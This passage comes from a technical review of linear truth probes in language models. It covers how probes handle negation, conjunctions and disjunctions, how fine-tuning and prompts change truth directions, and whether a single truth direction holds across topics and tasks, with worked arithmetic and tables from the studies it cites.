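| Model | Layer used | Topics passed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 12 and 13 of 32 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 13 of 40 | 4 of 6 |
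| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 12 and 13 of 32 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 33 of 80 | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 33 of 80 | 6 of 6 |

The threshold makes the middle of the table hard to interpret. A probe whose scores were unrelated to truth would still pass each topic about half the time, and at least four of the six topics about a third of the time. The trend from top to bottom is more convincing than any single row.

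The zero in the first row probably means that the probes for Llama-2-7B had inverted, because unrelated scores would fall below 0.5 on all six topics only about 2% of the time. The model may still have a consistent truth direction, since a longer $t_P$ next to a shorter $t_G$ would also invert the probes. Training a probe on both polarities could show whether the model has one.

These results also don't separate the effect of the layer from that of the model. The layer used for Llama-3.1-8B is about where Poulis and colleagues found $t_G$ and $t_P$ to be equally strong. An affirmative probe should be near chance there, with some topics above 0.5 and others below. A few layers later, it might have passed on all six topics. For Llama-2-7B, only the Spanish words gave a clear peak in the variance ratio, so the choice of layer depended largely on one topic.

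However, reading the activations too early can't explain every failure, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did badly on negated statements even in the last layers of their model. The cause there must be the training data, the model or something that happens in very late layers.

In a July 2026 preprint, Vicidomini found that $t_P$ was longer than $t_G$ in Qwen2.5-1.5B. This would fit the idea that small models lag behind, but it is weak evidence about the effect of size, or about how many dimensions truth has in general, because his method returns whichever of the two is longer. If their relative lengths change with depth, the method could return $t_P$ at one layer and $t_G$ at another layer of the same model.

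### OLMo 2 and Apertus before and after fine-tuning

*Represented but misread*, a single-author preprint from November 2026, comes closer to separating the effect of the model from that of the layer. It used activations from two thirds of the way through each model (about layer 21 of 32), well past the point where $t_G$ overtakes $t_P$ in Llama-3.1-8B. The affirmative probes for the base models of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B still inverted at that depth, so choosing a later layer does not fix the failure in every model.

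Probes trained on the negated statements made no errors, but the models' own answers varied widely. The study compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as answers for 748 true–false pairs of negated statements. It reports the results as a sensitivity, which the following table converts to AUROC:

| Model | Base model's answers | Final model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.71 | 0.99 |
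| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B (Think) | 1.00 | above 0.99 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models answered "False" almost every time, so their values reflect small differences in how strongly they preferred that answer. The Gemma base models gave the two answer words only about 18% and 25% of the total probability, which makes their values less reliable.

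Four of these models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, yet the results for their base versions range from mostly inverted to perfect. Size can't explain these differences, so training must matter. For OLMo 2 and Apertus, most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning. OLMo 2's fine-tuning data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true, and Apertus's contained an estimated 2,300, often with negations. These examples could have caused the improvement, but the study did not test this for negation.

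To find out where the improvement arises, *Represented but misread* combined the lower layers of one version of a model with the upper layers of another. When the first 8 layers came from the OLMo 2 base model and the other 24 from the fine-tuned one, the answers were as good as the fine-tuned model's. With 16 base layers, the AUROC fell to about 0.61, close to the base model's 0.67 on the same statements. In Apertus, 8 base layers did no harm, 12 reduced the AUROC to about 0.83, and 16 brought back the inversion, with an AUROC of about 0.25.

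The improvement thus depends mainly on layers 9 to 16, roughly the layers over which $t_G$ overtakes $t_P$ in Llama-3.1-8B. The models and measurements differ, but in both results the decisive step occurs in the same part of a 32-layer model.

A further experiment, using 100 of the pairs, copied the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model at selected tokens. In OLMo 2, copying only the activations over the statement at layer 12 closed 82% of the gap in sensitivity between the two models. The layers above were still the base model's, so they could already use a correctly encoded negated statement, but the base model lacked that encoding. For OLMo 2, this result fits the title *Represented but misread* rather poorly.

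In Apertus, the same copy closed at most 23% of the gap. The tokens after the statement, which contain the instruction to answer in one word, carried 96% of the improvement by layer 10. Two models that fail similarly on negation may therefore differ in where the failure arises.

Fine-tuning changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated statement, even when the statement comes before the question. The original prompt put the question first, so the question could have affected how the model processed the statement. But when the statement came first, copying its activations at layer 12 still closed 75% of the gap, so the order of the prompt doesn't explain the result.

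### How models compute "not"

Zhou and colleagues traced how Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B process negation in prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". They considered two mechanisms. A model might suppress words related to the concept after "not", or it might construct a representation of the whole negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid".

They found both, but construction was more prominent. To see what the middle layers contribute, they converted the outputs of attention, the component that moves information between tokens, directly into scores for words. In more than 80% of the examples, at least one of the layers they examined had a word related to the negated phrase among its ten most promoted words. In more than 30%, the most suppressed words included one related to the original concept. Another language model judged which words were related, and a single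 match was enough to count an example, so the percentages are higher than a stricter test would give.

Their results can be set beside those of Poulis and colleagues for the instruction-tuned version of the Llama model:

| Layers | Probes on complete statements | Completion of negated prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | affirmative probe nearly perfect, but inverted on negated statements | "not" almost perfectly readable at the negated concept |
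| 4–10 | inversion continues | |
| 12 | $t_G$ and $t_P$ equally strong | |
| around 14 | | attention brings the negated meaning to the last token |
| 16 | $t_G$ stronger than $t_P$ | |
| around 17 | | other attention heads promote the associated word |
| 17–25 | | later components promote words that fit the negated phrase |

The layers may not correspond exactly because the tasks differ, but the table suggests why an early probe fails. Information about "not" reaches the concept it negates by layer 4, but the combined meaning reaches the last token only around layer 14. Poulis and colleagues probed only the last token, so a model may have computed the negated meaning elsewhere in the sentence before their probes could find it.

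Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, tested a more explicit account of the combination. Their prompts gave one or more assumptions, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA". The model had to decide whether the claim must be true, must be false or remains open. For a single assumption, they propose that the model computes

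$$r=m\,p_a\,p_c$$

where $m$ is 1 if the assumption and the claim describe the same event and 0 if they do not, and $p_a$ and $p_c$ are +1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. A result of +1 means true, −1 means false and 0 means unknown. In the example, $r=1\cdot(-1)\cdot 1=-1$, so the claim is false. The truth of the city statements follows the same pattern, because it is the product of association and polarity.

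To test this, they searched for a small part of the activation that carries each variable, replaced it with the same part from another prompt, and checked whether the answer changed as the formula predicts. For the claim's polarity, the answer changed as predicted in 88% of cases in Qwen3-8B and 77% in Phi-4 Mini Instruct, even under the least favorable control condition. For the assumption's polarity, the figures were 70% and 68%.

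This is good evidence that some models represent polarity in a form they can combine with other information. But only three of the seven models Doan and colleagues considered exceeded 85% accuracy in all the preliminary tests. The prompts also supplied the facts, whereas a truth probe usually deals with facts the model has to recall.

A model can have such a mechanism and still answer incorrectly. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct gave the same answer to the negated version for 71% of the questions it answered correctly without the negation. The share was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 40% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 37% for Gemma 3-27B, the lowest of the eight. When the models changed their answer, they nearly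 always gave one of the right type, such as another city.

Some of these repetitions may occur because the chatbot treats "not" as a user's mistake, rather than because it fails to process the word. That would be reasonable, since hardly anyone asks what is not the capital of Spain. But this explanation is harder to reconcile with their finding that models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it, unless confidence also makes a mistake by the user seem more likely.

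Yoon and colleagues examined the mechanism most closely in Gemma 3 12B. Adding a negation shifted the last token's activation in much the same direction for every question. At layer 22, the shifts had an average cosine of 0.85 with the mean shift. Subtracting this shift at a nearby layer restored the original answer in up to 49% of cases. The shift therefore seems to indicate that a negation is present without specifying a new answer. Later layers then weaken the retrieval of the original answer, such as "Madrid", and promote a favored alternative, such as "Paris".

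This gives suppression a larger role than Zhou and colleagues found, perhaps because of the prompts. "Not gas" suggests "solid" or "liquid", whereas "not the capital of Spain" could describe almost any city. In both accounts, the associated answer competes with the effect of the negation and often outweighs it. Yoon and colleagues used this to design a training objective that requires a larger change in preference when the model is more confident in the original answer. Training with it reduced repeated answers and damaged the models' general abilities less than standard fine-tuning did.

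## What happens with "and" and "or"?

Compound statements also test whether a probe detects the truth of a whole statement. A conjunction, "both A and B", is true only if both parts are true, while a disjunction, "either A or B", is true if at least one part is. To judge a compound, a model has to recall two facts and apply the "and" or "or" that joins them. Probes trained on single statements often transfer to compounds, but a probe can score well on compounds without detecting whether the whole statement is true.

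### Building and balancing the datasets

Marks and Tegmark built the first sets, 1,500 conjunctions and 1,500 disjunctions, from their city statements. They used the templates "It is the case both that A and that B" and "It is the case either that A or that B".

If each part were true half the time, only a quarter of the conjunctions would be true, and a probe that called everything false would be 75% accurate. Discarding false conjunctions until half were true would restore the balance, but it would give the two parts a correlation of 0.25. Marks and Tegmark instead drew the parts independently and chose the probability that a part is true, $p$ for conjunctions and $q$ for disjunctions, so that half the compounds come out true:

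$$p^2=\tfrac12\;\Rightarrow\;p=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx0.707,\qquad (1-q)^2=\tfrac12\;\Rightarrow\;q=1-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx0.293$$

The second equation holds because a disjunction is false only when both parts are. The possible cases then have these shares:

| True parts | Share of conjunctions | "Both A and B" | Share of disjunctions | "Either A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | true | 8.6% | true |
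| 1 | 41.4% | false | 41.4% | true |
| 0 | 8.6% | false | 50.0% | false |

Knowing whether one part is true now gives no information about the other part, but it still gives a good deal of information about whether the whole statement is true. This is unavoidable in a balanced set, because both parts of a true conjunction are always true.

Bürger and colleagues extended the conjunctions to five more topics, with 500 statements in each new set. For disjunctions, they mostly used another template, which names one subject and two alternatives, as in "It is the case either that the city of Paris is in France or that it is in Japan". One alternative is correct half the time and the other is always wrong, so each statement has at most one true alternative. The order of the alternatives is random. The scientific facts were too varied for this template, so the disjunctions about them join two separate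 statements.

The template with one subject also avoids an ambiguity. People often understand "either A or B" to mean that only one is true. In the sets that join separate statements, about 17% of the disjunctions labeled true have two true parts, so they would be false on that reading.

### What shortcuts earn

The figures in this part are arithmetic based on the sampling rules, not published results.

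Probes read the activation at the end of the statement, so one obvious shortcut is to judge only the last part. For conjunctions, this is right when both parts are true (50% of statements) and when the last part is false (29.3%), so the accuracy is 79.3%. For disjunctions of two separate statements, it is right when the last part is true (29.3%) and when both parts are false (50%), so the accuracy is also 79.3%. For disjunctions with one subject and two alternatives, the accuracy is 75%. In each case, the AUROC equals the accuracy.

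A better shortcut is to add up the plausibility or association of the parts. Suppose each true part adds 1 to the score and each false part adds 0. True conjunctions then score 2 and false ones score 0 or 1, while true disjunctions score 1 or 2 and false ones score 0. The AUROC is therefore 1 for each kind of statement, even though the probe ignores the connective.

Testing this probe on conjunctions and disjunctions together would show that it can't tell true compounds from false ones. If a test set contained only compounds with exactly one true part, half of them conjunctions and half disjunctions, the probe would give every statement a score of 1. The conjunctions would all be false and the disjunctions all true, so the AUROC would be 0.5.

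A single threshold for both complete sets would also cause errors. With a threshold between 1 and 2, the probe gets every conjunction right but only 59% of the disjunctions of separate statements. A threshold between 0 and 1 reverses these figures, so the average over the two sets is 79% either way.

However, a probe could pass the pooled test by detecting the connective as well. If it adds 1 to the score whenever the statement contains "either", the scores become:

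| True parts | "Both A and B" | "Either A or B" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 (true) | 3 (true) |
| 1 | 1 (false) | 2 (true) |
| 0 | 0 (false) | 1 (false) |

A threshold of 1.5 now classifies everything correctly. "And" and "or" are therefore a weaker test than "not". A weighted sum of the two parts and the connective can separate true statements from false ones in any mixture of conjunctions and disjunctions, but no weighted sum of association and polarity can do this when affirmative and negated statements are mixed.

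The pooled test would therefore be most useful for probes trained only on single statements, which could not have learned to score statements with "either" higher. The test also works only if the researcher does not subtract a separate mean from each set. The conjunctions have 1.41 true parts on average and the disjunctions 0.59, so subtracting these means would put the threshold in the right place for both kinds, even for a probe that only counts true parts.

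### Transfer from affirmative and negated statements

Bürger and colleagues trained directions on more and more types of statement and measured how well each direction separated true conjunctions and disjunctions from false ones. A direction trained on affirmative and negated statements already worked well, and adding compound statements to the training data helped only marginally.

They also found that the probe separated true compounds from false ones better after training on both affirmative and negated statements than after training on affirmative statements alone. This is surprising if the probe is just adding up associations, because in compounds without "not", a strong association always goes with a true part, and training on both polarities removes much of that signal.

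One explanation is that true and false compounds, like true and false number comparisons, differ mainly along the general truth direction $t_G$ and very little along the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$. The $t_P$ component of an affirmative probe would then add only noise. If the two directions are perpendicular and equally long, and the activations scatter equally in all directions, removing $t_P$ increases the separation by a factor of $\sqrt2$, which would raise an AUROC of 0.85 to about 0.93. The improvement is therefore evidence against association being the main signal, but a probe could still be adding up the truth of the parts.

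Bürger and colleagues' classifier, TTPD, was more accurate than logistic regression and CCS, both on statements joined by "and" and on those joined by "or". All three were trained only on single statements.

### What remained after removing two directions

After removing $t_G$ and $t_P$ from the activations, Bürger and colleagues learned a direction from city statements alone, and it failed on other topics. But when they added conjunctions to the training data, the new direction separated true from false conjunctions and disjunctions on other topics too.

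Compound statements therefore seem to have some linear structure of their own, which different topics share. Bürger and colleagues regard it as minor, because adding compounds to the training data improved classification only slightly and because no large third component appeared when they included compounds in their principal component analysis.

This extra structure may represent the truth of a compound's earlier part, tracked separately by the model, rather than the truth of the whole. A single statement has no such part. A signal for the earlier part would carry over from conjunctions to disjunctions, because in both, a true part makes the whole more likely to be true.

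The absence of a third component doesn't settle the question either, because the analysis used only averages. If the model simply added a truth signal for each part along $t_G$, true conjunctions would contain 2 such signals and false ones 0.83 on average. That difference of 1.17 would lie along the same direction as the difference of 1 between true and false single statements, so no new component would appear.

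Splitting the false conjunctions into those with one true part and those with none would be more informative. A probe that detects whether the whole conjunction is true should give both groups about the same score. A probe that adds up the parts should score conjunctions with one true part halfway between those with none and those with two.

### Four probes on six topics

Bao and colleagues trained their four kinds of probe on single statements, both affirmative and negated, from all six topics. They tested the probes on conjunctions and disjunctions of affirmative statements. In Llama-3.1-8B, every probe passed on every topic, and the probes also passed in Mistral-7B. Scores tended to be higher in more capable models.

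As in their negation test, a probe passed if its AUROC was above 0.5. That is even easier here, because a probe that judged only the last part of a compound would reach 0.75 or 0.79. Memorizing facts would have hurt a probe in the negation test, but it would help here because the compounds repeat facts from the training data without changing their truth.

Disjunctions had clearly lower scores than conjunctions for animals, chemical elements and Spanish words. Bao and colleagues suggest that Llama-3.1-8B finds disjunctions harder to interpret. The template could also contribute. Suppose that a probe adds up two noisy scores, one for each part, and that true and false parts differ by $d$ standard deviations. With independent, bell-shaped noise, the AUROCs are

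$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{and}}=0.83\,\Phi(d/2)+0.17\,\Phi(d),\qquad \text{AUROC}_{\text{or}}=\Phi(d/2)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the second formula applies to disjunctions with one subject. Conjunctions have an advantage because some of the false ones contain two false parts, which makes them easier to recognize.

| AUROC on single statements | Conjunctions | Disjunctions with one subject |
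|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The template thus accounts for a difference of one or two hundredths, probably too little to explain a clear gap. An unclear "it" also seems an unlikely explanation, because Bao and colleagues replaced the pronoun in the second alternative with the full subject. The ambiguity of "either" can't be responsible, because the disjunctions on these three topics never have two true parts.

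Disjunctions had already caused trouble in an older model, Llama-2-13b-chat, which *how well do truth probes generalise* tested. In the comments on that post, Marks writes that probes had never transferred well between the city disjunctions and his other datasets, and that he doesn't know why. These disjunctions join two separate statements, so some true ones do have two true parts. But even if the model treated all of those as false, an otherwise perfect ranking would only fall to an AUROC of about 0.91.

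The same post found that probes trained on conjunctions of city statements generalized well, which surprised Marks. He suggests that conjunctions may help to distinguish truth from correct recall of a fact. Another possible explanation is that a conjunction gives a probe two facts per training example, and averaging over more facts could produce a cleaner direction even if the probe only adds up the parts.

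### From arithmetic to conjunctions

Poulis and colleagues included 1,594 conjunctions of city statements as task F2. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on these conjunctions were nearly perfect from early to middle layers. The early scores are consistent with adding up associations, because probes trained on affirmative statements still gave reversed results on negated ones in layers 4 to 10. In Marks and Tegmark's plots for LLaMA-2-13B, true and false conjunctions separated visibly only in later layers than simple statements did, but the plots showed just the two directions of greatest variation.

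At layer 25, a probe trained on simple affirmative city statements transferred well to conjunctions. A probe trained on single arithmetic operations, such as "37 + 15 = 52", had an average AUROC of 0.96 over affirmative, negated and conjoined city statements, so its AUROC on conjunctions was at least about 0.87, even if it was perfect on the other two sets. When the model was prompted to assess correctness, the average rose to 1.0, so the AUROC on conjunctions was also close to 1.

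This is the best evidence that a probe's success on compounds doesn't depend on association between words. The arithmetic probe had seen no cities or countries in training, so it couldn't have memorized any of the facts. A score near 1 also rules out the shortcut of judging only the last part. The model's activation at the end of a conjunction must therefore contain information about both parts, in a form similar to its signal for a correct equation, though that information could still be a sum of two judgments.

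### When adding up the parts is not enough

The counting tasks use statements about how many cities in a list are in a given country, and are harder to solve by addition. With two cities, the model can check each one and combine the results, much as with a conjunction. Poulis and colleagues found that probes behaved similarly on the two-city task and F2.

With five cities, a statement is true only if the count matches the stated number. It is false if the count is too high or too low, so no weighted sum of the two numbers can separate true from false. A probe trained on simple city statements transferred much less well to this task. A probe trained on counting with two cities reached an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.82 for one trained on the five-city task.

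Poulis and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of the task, since the model has to keep track of a count. They acknowledge that the statements are also longer, which is a possible confound. But the drop also occurs where adding up judgments about the parts is no longer enough to judge the whole statement. Good transfer to "and" and "or" therefore shows that a probe's signal covers more than one fact, but it is weak evidence that the model represents whether the whole statement is true.

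## Is there one truth direction for every topic, task and context?

A probe trained on lists of two cities does badly on lists of five, and researchers have reported many failures of this kind. Whether they count against a "universal" truth direction depends on what the word means. The literature uses it in at least four senses:

- One direction works for different topics, such as cities and chemical elements.
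- It works for different sentence forms, such as negations and conjunctions.
- It works for different tasks and contexts, such as recalling a fact, checking a sum or answering a user.
- A similar arrangement of directions recurs in different language models.

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger and colleagues use "universal" mainly to mean across sentence forms and model families. The same two-dimensional pattern recurs across families, but the directions themselves can't be the same in models whose activations have different entries. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) claims universality across tasks, and *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) concludes the opposite. Either could be right without contradicting Bürger and colleagues, because a direction could separate true from false statements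 whether or not they are negated and still fail on arithmetic.

Poulis and colleagues also distinguish the truth of a statement the model reads from the correctness of an answer it writes. Azizian and colleagues study answers. Suppose a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A probe for what the model represents as true should then label the answer "Sydney" as true. A classifier for correct answers has to detect the error from something else, perhaps signs of uncertainty, which may differ between tasks. Poor transfer of answer classifiers between tasks is therefore weak evidence against a shared truth direction for statements.

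### Training on forty datasets

A linear probe separates correct from incorrect text with a hyperplane, a flat surface perpendicular to the truth direction. Liu and colleagues looked for one hyperplane that would work for many tasks. They collected 49 datasets in 17 groups, trained probes on the 41 datasets in 14 of the groups, and tested them on the eight in the other three, which covered short-answer questions, summaries and sentence completion. Most of the experiments used LLaMA2-7b-chat.

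They also trained probes on TruthfulQA alone, a benchmark of questions that people often answer with a popular falsehood. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Method | TruthfulQA training, TruthfulQA test | TruthfulQA training, eight other datasets | 41 training datasets, same eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.3 | 54.4 | 69.2 |
| Mass-mean | 77.1 | 50.7 | 70.5 |
| Asking the model itself | 63.0 | 63.3 | 64.8 |

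Probes trained on one dataset barely generalized to others. Training on diverse data helped a great deal, and ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. On Mistral-7B, the mass-mean probe reached 77%.

Liu and colleagues joined the outputs of selected attention heads from different layers into one long vector and used it as the probe's input, so their hyperplane doesn't correspond to a direction in any single layer. Probes on ordinary layer activations were at least three points less accurate.

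Where a dataset supplied only correct texts, GPT-4 wrote most of the wrong ones, so a probe could learn to recognize GPT-4's style. This possible confound may explain why the summaries were so easy to learn. When Liu and colleagues added training examples from the test datasets, the accuracy of logistic regression rose from 64% to 90% on one set of summaries and from 81% to 96% on the other.

Sentence completion largely avoids this problem because the datasets include wrong endings. The mass-mean probe averaged 68% on these datasets, compared with about 60% for the model's own probabilities. But the correct ending of a short story is only more plausible than the alternative, not true. If one direction works for both trivia questions and story endings, it must represent something broader than truth, such as whether a text is a fitting response.

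### Two explanations for the gain

Diverse training data could help because the model has one general truth direction, and a probe trained on narrow data mixes that direction with features of its dataset. Or the model may have many truth directions that only partly overlap, and a probe trained on all the data averages them.

A simple model shows which results can distinguish these explanations. Suppose that the true and false statements in dataset $i$ differ by

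$$\delta_i=a\,u+b\,v_i$$

where $u$ is a direction that all datasets share and $v_i$ is specific to one dataset. All these directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and the activations scatter with a standard deviation of 1. A mass-mean probe trained on $k$ datasets then separates true from false statements by the following numbers of standard deviations:

$$d_{\text{seen}}=\sqrt{a^2+\tfrac{b^2}{k}},\qquad d_{\text{unseen}}=\frac{a^2}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2/k}}$$

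The first formula applies to new statements from the training datasets and the second to a dataset that the probe has never seen. With the best threshold, accuracy is the cumulative normal $\Phi(d/2)$:

| Training and test data | Weak shared direction ($a=1$, $b=3$) | No shared direction ($a=0$, $b=3$) |
|---|---|---|
| one dataset, same dataset | 94% | 93% |
| one dataset, another dataset | 56% | 50% |
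| 41 datasets, one of the 41 | 71% | 59% |
| 41 datasets, an unseen dataset | 67% | 50% |

Liu and colleagues' results resemble the middle column, which makes them hard to explain without some shared structure. A probe's success on the datasets it was trained on is much weaker evidence of this, because a pooled probe can succeed on them even when they share no structure.

However, the structure need not be common to all tasks. One feature might connect trivia with science questions, and another might connect summaries with stories. Accuracy would still rise with more training tasks, because a larger collection would be more likely to include one that shares a feature with the unseen task.

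### Arithmetic, counting and the word "Answer"

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on simple equations transfer to statements about cities, which is good evidence for a direction that covers different tasks. But Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on equations with two operations transferred only weakly to cities and had an AUROC below 0.65 on equations with three operations.

Some of the harder tasks had no clear truth direction of their own. When a probe was trained and tested on counting cities, its AUROC fell from about 1.0 for lists of two cities to about 0.8 for lists of three, and changed little for lists of four or five. At layer 25, the truth direction explained 17% of the variance in activations for simple city statements, 1.1% for counting over five cities and 0.5% for equations with three operations.

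If the model hasn't computed the answer by the last token, no direction can separate true from false, so these low scores are weak evidence against a general direction. The failed transfer from two cities to five is stronger evidence, because a probe trained on the five-city task did find a signal.

Poulis and colleagues also tested whether asking the model to judge a statement changes the truth direction. They put "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple, negated and conjoined city statements, the truth directions found with this prompt were almost perpendicular to those found without it. In some layers, probes trained on simple or negated statements without the prompt did much worse on the prompted versions. But differently worded instructions produced directions very similar to one another.

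Transfer from arithmetic also improved. Across all the instruction prompts, even the probes trained on two operations averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on the three city tasks. In the Gemma models, transfer improved mainly from counting to simpler city statements.

Control prompts help explain this. Changing the colon after "Answer" to a full stop made little difference. Removing "Answer" but keeping the question brought the directions back close to those from plain statements. Prompts that kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with a nonsense sentence or a request to read the statement also changed the directions, though less, and didn't produce the same improvement in transfer.

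The improvement therefore seems to need both the question and the cue. After "Answer:", a probe may be picking up the model's upcoming "yes" or "no" instead of a property of the statement. That signal would be the same for sums and cities. It could be useful in practice, but it would not show that the model represents the truth of both in the same way while it reads them. Poulis and colleagues did not analyze the models' answers, so this explanation remains uncertain.

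### What a preceding sentence changes

Context can also change whether a statement is true. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested probes on a hypothesis placed after a related premise. In one dataset, SNLI, the premise describes a picture that the model isn't given, such as "Four children are playing in some water", and the hypothesis might be "The children are wet". In the other, EntailmentBank, the premises are facts that help answer a school science question. The researchers affirmed or denied each premise by adding "is correct" or "is incorrect".

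For logistic regression on Llama-2-7B, the average probabilities that the hypothesis was true were:

| Dataset and training | Supporting premise, affirmed | Supporting premise, denied | No premise | Contradicting premise, denied | Contradicting premise, affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, without premises | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| EntailmentBank, with premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
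| SNLI, without premises | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| SNLI, with premises | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

The output of a probe trained only on hypotheses shifted the right way when the premises were affirmed. This suggests that a truth direction carries over from isolated statements to statements in context.

Denied premises had much less effect than they should. On EntailmentBank this is defensible, because the premise is a scientific fact that the model may treat as true even when the prompt calls it incorrect. On SNLI the model has no other source of information about the picture, yet the probe trained without premises gave slightly higher scores when the supporting premise was denied. It may have responded to the association between playing in water and being wet. Schouten and colleagues also point out that the wording of SNLI hypotheses tends to reveal their label, so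 the premise may have had little influence on the probe's scores. Neither explanation suggests that the probe detected the denial.

Irrelevant text affected the probes too. For the EntailmentBank probe trained without premises, an unrelated premise shifted the score 0.90 times as much as the real premise did, and a string of random characters shifted it 1.04 times as much. Training with premises reduced these ratios to 0.58 and 0.52.

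In another experiment, the researchers moved Llama-2-13B's activations for affirmed premises towards "false". This lowered the probability of entailed hypotheses by up to about ten percentage points and raised the probability of contradicted ones. The model therefore seems to use information along these directions when it draws an inference.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how far a relevant passage rotates the truth direction in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They prompted each model to support and to refute each statement, then subtracted the activation before the false reply from the activation before the true one. They did this with and without the passage. The two resulting vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers, and the angle between them was smallest in the middle layers, around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Passages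 that contradicted what the model had learned produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it.

But the angle doesn't depend on which reply is true. Swapping the labels of a statement reverses both vectors, and

$$\cos(-v_c,-v_{nc})=\cos(v_c,v_{nc})$$

Random labels would have given exactly the same angles. The measurement shows how a passage changes the difference between supporting and refuting a statement, which may or may not involve the model's representation of truth.

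### Statements that are neither true nor false

All these probes treat a statement as either true or false for the model. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad add a third possibility, that the model's knowledge supports neither the statement nor its negation. They built affirmative and negated statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and used invented names for the third class, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

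The study tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. It used conformal prediction to let ordinary probes abstain. This method turns a probe's score into a set of labels meant to include the right one with a chosen probability. A statement counted as "neither" unless the set contained exactly one of "true" and "false". Even with the option to abstain, the mass-mean probe and TTPD often confidently labeled statements about invented places as true or false.

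The paper's own probe, sAwMIL, learns separate directions for "true", "false" and "neither", and looks for the signal at every token instead of just the last. It was more accurate than the older probes and transferred better between datasets, but the comparison puts the older probes at a disadvantage because they weren't trained on the "neither" class. Their poor scores on three classes don't show that their directions fail to separate true from false on a new topic.

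Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites, and concluded that models don't encode truth and falsehood symmetrically. They reported an effective rank of 1.93 for sAwMIL and 1.73 for a simpler three-class probe. An effective rank of 1 means that the two directions lie on one line, and 2 means that they are perpendicular. On the usual definition, the reported values correspond to cosines of about −0.5 and −0.8.

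A symmetric truth direction could produce the same result. Suppose that true statements lie at $(1,f)$, false ones at $(-1,f)$ and those with invented names at $(0,0)$, where the first coordinate is truth and the second is how familiar the names are. If each direction is the mean of one class minus the mean of the other two, then

$$\theta_{\text{true}}=\big(\tfrac32,\tfrac f2\big),\quad \theta_{\text{false}}=\big(-\tfrac32,\tfrac f2\big),\qquad \cos(\theta_{\text{true}},\theta_{\text{false}})=\frac{f^2-9}{f^2+9}$$

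This gives −0.8 for $f=1$ and −0.5 for $f=\sqrt3$, even though true and false differ along only one axis. The experiments show that a probe needs more than one axis to recognize statements the model knows nothing about, but they don't rule out a single axis for truth itself. The third class might also represent unfamiliar names rather than missing knowledge.

### Perpendicular directions that agree

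Much of the case against a general truth direction is based on the angles between directions found for different tasks. Azizian and colleagues found that linear classifiers for different tasks had little similarity, and that classifiers limited to a few entries of the activation used almost entirely different entries for each task. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared directions for correct answers on ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA and the biology part of MMLU in five models. No cosine was above 0.31, and most were between −0.17 and 0.17.

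Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, explain why such angles can mislead. Activations vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along the rest, but an ordinary cosine counts every direction equally. They therefore weight it by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

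For example, suppose activations have two entries with standard deviations of 100 and 1, and two probes have weights $(1,10)$ and $(1,-10)$. Their ordinary cosine is −0.98, so they look nearly opposite. The weighted cosine is +0.98, because the second entry barely affects either score.

In Ying and colleagues' experiments, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one of the probes was trained for that dataset and is nearly perfect, any probe whose scores correlate strongly with it will also do well. The weighted cosine therefore describes transfer well but doesn't independently explain it.

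Low ordinary cosines are therefore compatible with a shared direction. But Azizian and colleagues also found failures of transfer that this doesn't explain. Mixing tasks and probes did not solve the problem, and they suggest this is because activations from different tasks form separate clusters.

### A spectrum of truth directions

Ying and colleagues propose that both sides are partly right. According to their hypothesis, a model has some directions that work for almost all kinds of truth, some that work for several kinds and some that work for only one. They tested five kinds, with probes on the average activation over the reply at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct:

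| Kind of truth | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
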